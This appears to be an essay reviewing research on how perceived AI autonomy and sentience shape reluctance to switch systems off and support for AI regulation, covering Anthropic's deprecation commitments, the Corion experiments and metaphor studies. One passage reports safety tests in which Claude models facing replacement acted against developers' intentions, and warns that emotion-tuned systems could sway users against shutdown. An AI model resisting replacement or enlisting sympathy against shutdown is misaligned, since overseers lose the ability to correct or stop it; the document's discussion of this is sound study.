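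Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to make retirement less final. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company said that replacing a model has drawbacks even when the new one is better. Some users value the old model, researchers lose access to it, and the model itself might have welfare that matters. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, as Haggstrom explains in *On model weight preservation*. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make a model what it is. The company will also interview models before retiring them and record their preferences. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised these steps but called for practical ways to keep old models available to people.

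Anthropic's statement comes close to portraying Claude models as quasi-persons, since it says they show "signs of human-like cognitive and psychological sophistication." The company still retires them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3 became the first to go through the full retirement process on January 5, 2026. A company can take a model's possible interests seriously and still switch it off, particularly if it expects to be able to restart it. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models available to the public again.

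### Is reluctance a danger or a reasonable precaution?

People who see reluctance to switch a system off as a danger can point out that it is easy to produce. A single scripted sentence persuaded almost a third of Horstmann's participants to leave a robot on, and companies already use similar tactics to keep customers talking. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A system might also resist shutdown in other ways. Anthropic reports that in some safety tests, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse were motivated to act against their developers' intentions. If such a system could also win its operators' sympathy, they might hesitate to switch it off when they most needed to.

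Hromatko and colleagues regard reluctance to switch off a robot as an evolutionary mismatch. Humans evolved to respond to other people's fear and distress, but robots can now trigger the same responses. On this view, sparing a faulty robot because it begs is a mistake, much like fearing a realistic rubber spider.

The opposing argument is that this assumes an answer to the main question, whether AI systems can have feelings. A robot reciting a researcher's sentence presumably feels no fear, but it doesn't follow that no AI system ever will. If people are unsure whether a system can suffer, it may be reasonable for them to hesitate before destroying it, as it would be with an unfamiliar animal. Anthropic justifies its commitments partly as precautions, because it is unsure whether models have welfare.

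Even if that argument is right, people's reluctance to switch systems off in these experiments is a poor guide to which systems deserve protection. People responded to pleas, and a plea is weak evidence of suffering when a programmer can script it or a language model can learn it from human writing. A system that could suffer but never mentioned it would get little sympathy. Being unsure whether a system suffers is a better reason to investigate what is happening inside it than to do what it asks.

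Much of the disagreement also depends on what switching off involves. Bartneck's participants believed they were erasing a personality forever, and Hromatko's were deleting years of memories. An authority can usually stop a dangerous system just by halting it, and can keep the weights and memories while people decide what to do. If the system turns out to have interests, pausing it will have done much less harm than deleting it. The two sides could therefore agree to halt first and delete later, if at all. They would still disagree about cases where keeping a copy is itself dangerous because someone might steal it or start it again.

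They might also disagree about who should be able to switch a system off. The #Keep4o campaign shows that attached users can get a company to reverse a decision within days. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because it was dangerous, the same pressure would have worked against safety. But OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade, so the protest doesn't show that users would defend a model they believed to be dangerous. Responses to the imagined home robot give some reason to doubt that they would. The robot pleaded, and its owners were told only that it might be a threat, but participants' average willingness to reset it, inferred from the published statistics, was still a little over 8 out of 10.

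## Support for regulation and bans

Someone who reads that the refund chatbot sets its own goals may come to see AI as more dangerous without wanting a new law. Danger is a reason to regulate, but people also have to believe that a rule would work, that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and that the government should impose it. How much agency and experience people see in AI doesn't determine whether they believe these things. Even so, the model came close to firmly predicting that people would want strict rules for a machine that directs itself and feels nothing.

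### Four versions of one assistant

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* provides the most direct test. Pauketat and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. The descriptions presented Corion as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

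The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and "acts completely independently from others in the world." When a cool breeze enters the room, it switches itself on and abandons its calculations to read about wind and heat. The nonautonomous version stays off until someone needs a calculation. The sentient Corion "has unlimited sensing capacities" and moods, and it feels "intense pleasure" at the breeze, while the nonsentient version feels nothing.

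| Description of Corion | Closest place in the grid | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Tool | Fairly well, though it can solve problems |
| Autonomous only | Self-directing machine without feeling | Well |
| Sentient only | Animal | Poorly |
| Both | Quasi-person | Fairly well, though it is more independent than most companions or colleagues |

The sentient-only description never compares Corion to an animal. This Corion also differs from animals because it waits for someone to switch it on instead of acting on its own, and it does calculations that few animals can. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that a sentient AI without autonomy is hard to imagine. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how portraying AI as an animal would affect support for regulation.

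Autonomy isn't quite the same as agency either. In a pilot study, participants associated autonomy with free will, independence, self-control and choosing one's own goals. These associations combine the self-control that Gray and colleagues included in agency with the will of one's own that Haslam had in mind.

After the description, every participant read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. Even the version meant to resemble a tool therefore appeared as a wronged employee, which may have made the four portrayals more alike.

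Participants then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. These questions measured perceived harm with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people." They also measured support for banning three kinds of advanced AI, including AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI. Two measures of moral consideration covered how people should treat AIs and whether fairness applies to AIs.

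The table shows how much each capacity changed the answers, in standard deviations. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| | Perceived mind | Good treatment | Fairness | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (254 people): autonomy | +1.47 | +0.44 | +0.33 | +0.28 | n.s. |
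| Experiment 2 (256 people): sentience | +2.14 | n.s. | +0.26 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Experiment 3 (741 people): autonomy | +0.82 | +0.22 | n.s. | +0.24 | n.s. |
| Experiment 3: sentience | +2.49 | +0.41 | +0.26 | n.s. | −0.15 |
| Experiment 4 (1,451 people): autonomy | +0.71 | +0.24 | +0.18 | +0.11 | n.s. |
| Experiment 4: sentience | +1.97 | +0.28 | +0.24 | n.s. | n.s. |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but it never increased support for bans. This counts against the model's prediction about self-directing machines. Experiment 4 was large enough to rule out an effect on support for bans much larger than 0.1 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale.

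Sentience increased support for bans in Experiment 2 but reduced it in Experiment 3. Pauketat and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news coverage of AI had changed. It also labeled autonomy and sentience as separate capacities, which may have clashed with participants' own idea of sentience. Experiment 4 dropped the labels, and sentience neither increased nor reduced support.

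Experiment 2 also differed in leaving Corion's autonomy unspecified, so participants could infer it. They rated the sentient Corion 1.64 standard deviations more autonomous than the nonsentient one. This gap shrank to about 0.4 standard deviations in the later experiments, which specified both sentience and autonomy. Inferred autonomy could explain why sentience made AI seem more harmful only in Experiment 2. It doesn't explain the greater support for bans, because autonomy alone didn't increase that support in Experiment 1.

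The three effects of sentience on support for bans average almost exactly zero when weighted by sample size. But by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce results this far apart less than 1% of the time. Some difference between the experiments probably affected the results, but nobody has established which one.

The results for moral consideration were more consistent. Each capacity generally increased it, although two of the increases narrowly missed statistical significance. In the two experiments that combined the descriptions, people gave AI the least moral consideration when Corion had neither capacity, and one capacity usually raised it about as much as both did. People therefore don't seem to reserve moral consideration for things that feel, which fits the results of the mind survey.

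### Seeing danger without wanting a ban

In all four experiments, people who thought AI was more harmful were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. So it seems odd that autonomy could raise perceived harm without also raising support for bans.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose the whole correlation (r) exists because perceived harm makes people want bans. With both changes in standard deviations, the effect should then be:

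expected change in support for bans = r × change in perceived harm

The next table applies this to the three experiments that varied autonomy. Its last column gives the smallest effect that each experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting.

| | Change in perceived harm | r | Expected change in support for bans | Observed difference, in either direction | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
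| Experiment 1 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 4 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The expected changes were all too small for the experiments to detect reliably, so fear of AI may still affect support for bans. The results show that calling an assistant autonomous frightens people too little to change their policy views much, even if fear strongly affects those views.

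The correlation may also come from a general distrust of new technology. Someone with that distrust will probably agree both that AI is harmful and that governments should ban some of it. Reading about Corion might make this person slightly more worried about AI without changing that distrust. Many Americans were already worried before they read about Corion. In a 2023 survey that Pauketat and colleagues cite, 48 percent of adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction.

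The questions may also have failed to match readers' fears. A reader alarmed by an assistant that turns itself on might want a reliable off switch, safety tests or a law making its owner pay for damage, but the questions were about bans. One was a ban on AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with an office assistant. Support for the ban on sentient AI is also hard to interpret, because people might fear such systems or worry that they would suffer. However, leaving that item out of the analysis of Experiment 1 did not change the result.

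Support for regulation and bans may depend more on what an AI has done, or might do, than on what kind of mind it has. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, openly alarming articles made readers noticeably more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but the experiment did not measure support for bans.

### Robots that can disregard commands

An earlier study, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), did find that presenting robots as autonomous increased opposition to robotics research. Participants watched a video of several robots and learned either that the robots could disregard human commands or that they could only follow them. Those who learned that the robots could disregard commands saw robots in general as a greater threat to people's safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots.

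Several differences might explain why Corion did not have this effect.

| | Robots in the video | Corion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One study | Three experiments that varied autonomy, with 2,446 American adults |
| What participants encountered | A video of several physical robots | A written description of one software assistant |
| What autonomy meant | The ability to disregard human commands | Turning itself on and choosing its own goals |
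| Policy outcome | Opposition to robotics research | Support for bans on advanced AI, such as AI-enhanced humans |

The most important difference is probably in what autonomy means, because a robot that can ignore an order to stop is dangerous, while an assistant that reads about the wind instead of doing its sums is only unhelpful. The robots also had bodies, and seeing several of them on film may have made the danger more vivid than a list of statements about Corion did.

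The outcome also followed more directly from what participants had seen, since anyone frightened by a robot has an obvious reason to oppose research that would produce more robots. Corion's readers, by contrast, read about one assistant and were asked about a global ban on something else.

Złotowski and colleagues also found that perceived threats statistically accounted for the greater opposition to research. But this analysis relies partly on the correlation between feeling threatened and opposing research, and a general dislike of robots could have contributed to that correlation. By contrast, an exploratory analysis of Pauketat and colleagues' fourth experiment linked Corion's perceived autonomy to perceived harm but not to support for bans.

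Researchers could test which difference matters by describing Corion as able to ignore its owner's instructions, then asking people whether they support limits on assistants like it. If support rose, disobedience would be a better explanation than autonomy in general.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

None of these studies compared AI to an animal. The closest test of an animal metaphor in policy is about crime. Cheng and colleagues cited it as evidence that metaphors can change opinions. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. People wanted to capture the beast and then kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread.

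The researchers expected people to treat crime in the same way when a report used one of these metaphors. Participants read about rising crime in the invented city of Addison, and both versions gave the same statistics. Most then proposed a solution, which the researchers classified as enforcement (such as more police or prisons) or social reform (such as better schools or less poverty). In Experiments 4 and 5, participants instead chose which of four issues to investigate.

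| | How people encountered "beast" or "virus" | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Metaphor in two sentences of the report | 74% | 56% |
| Experiment 2 | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| Experiment 3 | Gave a synonym for the word, then read a report without it | 64% | 65% |
| Experiment 4 | One word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| Experiment 5 | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

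The metaphor seemed to influence people only when it came early enough to affect how they read the rest of the report. Thinking about the word "beast" was not enough. Few participants realized that the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 3 percent named it as the most influential part of the report, and most named the crime figures.

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to find out what caused it. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem," as well as versions without phrases that could have extended either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened."

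In four experiments with 1,790 Dutch and American participants, the metaphor made no detectable difference. The largest, with 1,026 participants, scored each person's two preferred policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average score was 1.05 with "beast", 1.09 with "virus" and 1.10 with "problem".

People's policy preferences changed after they read about crime. In the two experiments that also asked about policies beforehand, average scores rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people read. But the question beforehand was about crime in the country's ten largest cities, and the one afterward was about a city where crime had risen sharply, so people may reasonably have wanted different policies for the two.

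The dispute then centered on neighborhood watch programs, one of the five policies on the list, which researchers had counted as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that people's rating of the programs, on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), had fallen from 59 in the earlier research to 37 in 2014.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted the programs as reform and reanalyzed part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. Readers of the beast version were now 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than readers of the virus version. A new experiment produced a gap of 5.1 points. With the old classification, the combined data had shown a gap in the opposite direction. The new ratings justify the change, but the result is not strong evidence because it depends on how researchers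 classify one answer.

Their second new experiment avoids this problem by offering 521 people only two policies, more street patrols or school reform. Sixty-one percent of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. That 8-point gap is about a third of the gap between Republicans (71 percent) and Democrats (49 percent). In 2011, the researchers had reported that the metaphor could matter more than political party.

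A smaller replication, Christmann and Göhring's (2016) *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found a similar pattern among 115 German speakers. Its result is harder to interpret because the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test that left out answers mixing reform and enforcement equally, about a quarter of the total.

Research on other political metaphors also suggests that their average effect is small. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Metaphors moved opinions in the expected direction by an average of 0.11 standard deviations compared with nonmetaphorical versions. The analysis included Steen and colleagues' experiments but left out the original beast and virus study, which had no neutral version.

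| What the metaphor changed, or what was measured | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Only the wording, such as calling politics a "battle" | 0.04 |
| The whole perspective, such as covering an election as a contest of strategies | 0.22 |
| Beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is | 0.29 |
| Attitudes, such as which policy people prefer | 0.10 |

An effect of 0.04 is tiny. About 52 percent of people who read the metaphor would score above the average for the literal version, compared with 50 percent if the metaphor had no effect. Changing the whole perspective had a larger effect, which fits the idea that stronger portrayals of AI have more influence than single verbs. Metaphors also changed beliefs more than attitudes. Similarly, with Corion, autonomy changed beliefs about harm but not support for bans.

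These results give some reason to expect that calling AI a beast would slightly increase support for restraining it. They don't show that animal metaphors generally do this, because participants imagined a predator terrorizing a city, and a gentler animal would suggest different policies. They also compare a beast with a virus, so they don't show how a beast compares with a tool. The crime policies targeted people, while a law about AI could restrict the system itself or impose duties on its developer or owner.

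### The creature and the normal technology

Public debate about AI uses many more metaphors than the experiments do. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, identified 49 types by grouping 685 metaphors from a research database into themes and comparing them with those in 82 earlier studies. One common metaphor in AI policy is the race, which emphasizes speed and draws attention away from safety, according to research that Stone cites. A government that thinks it is in a race may resist regulation whether it regards AI as a tool or a creature.

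Stone describes well-chosen metaphors as highly persuasive, which seems too strong given the average effects Brugman and colleagues found. But the experiments behind those averages mostly measured how readers responded to a single text. Politicians and journalists who use a metaphor for years might change which policies people consider.

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave the best-known recent description of AI as a creature in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He recalled being afraid, as a child, of shapes in a dark bedroom that turned out to be harmless objects when the light came on. With AI, he argued, people have turned on the light and found real creatures.

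Clark's creature doesn't need to have feelings, and it resembles the self-directing machine at least as much as an animal. In a preamble to the published speech, Clark wrote that the argument did not depend on whether AI systems are really sentient or self-aware. Clark was frightened because they behave as if they know their own situation, a sign of complex processes inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. Clark also expected that systems that help design their successors would eventually develop their own ideas about how they should be designed.

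Readers responded differently to Clark's essay. Marginal Revolution's *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025) emphasized his point that people are growing intelligent systems too complex for them to understand. Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, noted that Clark had not firmly concluded how imminent the danger was. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit the company.

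Sacks criticizes Anthropic's motives, but that doesn't show that AI systems are predictable. His criticism is still a reason for caution, because a company can benefit when people believe it has built something extraordinary. A better way to test Clark's claim is to check whether developers can explain and predict what their systems do. Outsiders can check this without deciding whether to call the systems creatures.

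In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people and organizations learned to use them. They described AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argued that this does not require drastic measures. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, partly because society would then depend too heavily on those few. They preferred to make society better able to withstand and recover from attacks and failures.

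Kapoor and Narayanan have since made it clearer that "normal" did not mean unimportant. They now reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of existing institutions as they are. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and treat the automation of AI research as a serious possibility, but they still think AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They recommend reforming institutions and regard resilience as the defense that governments have neglected most.

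The two positions are closer on policy than the labels "creature" and "normal technology" suggest. Clark's speech urged the public to demand more information from AI companies, including data on jobs and mental health and details of systems that misbehave, but it did not ask for a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan want institutions to change substantially. The two sides disagree mainly about how predictable AI is and how fast it will transform society, and neither position depends on whether AI can feel.

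### Strict rules for tools, protection for creatures

Calling something a tool does not imply that it should have few rules. Anyone can buy a hammer, but an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators have certified it. Nobody thinks the aircraft has a mind, but regulators are strict because a failure could kill hundreds of people. Supporters of state laws that deny AI personhood often call AI a tool, yet Ohio's bill to deny AI personhood would also require developers to prioritize safety.

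Calling something a creature leaves just as many options open. Most people can keep a cat without a license, while many places restrict or forbid keeping tigers. Regarding something as a creature can also justify both laws that protect the public from it, as leash laws do with dogs, and laws that protect it from its owner, as cruelty laws do.

Researchers could therefore ask separately about safety tests, liability, emergency shutdown, bans and protection for AI systems, and the answers might well move in different directions. In Pauketat and colleagues' third experiment, making Corion sentient increased moral consideration for AI and slightly reduced support for banning advanced forms of it.
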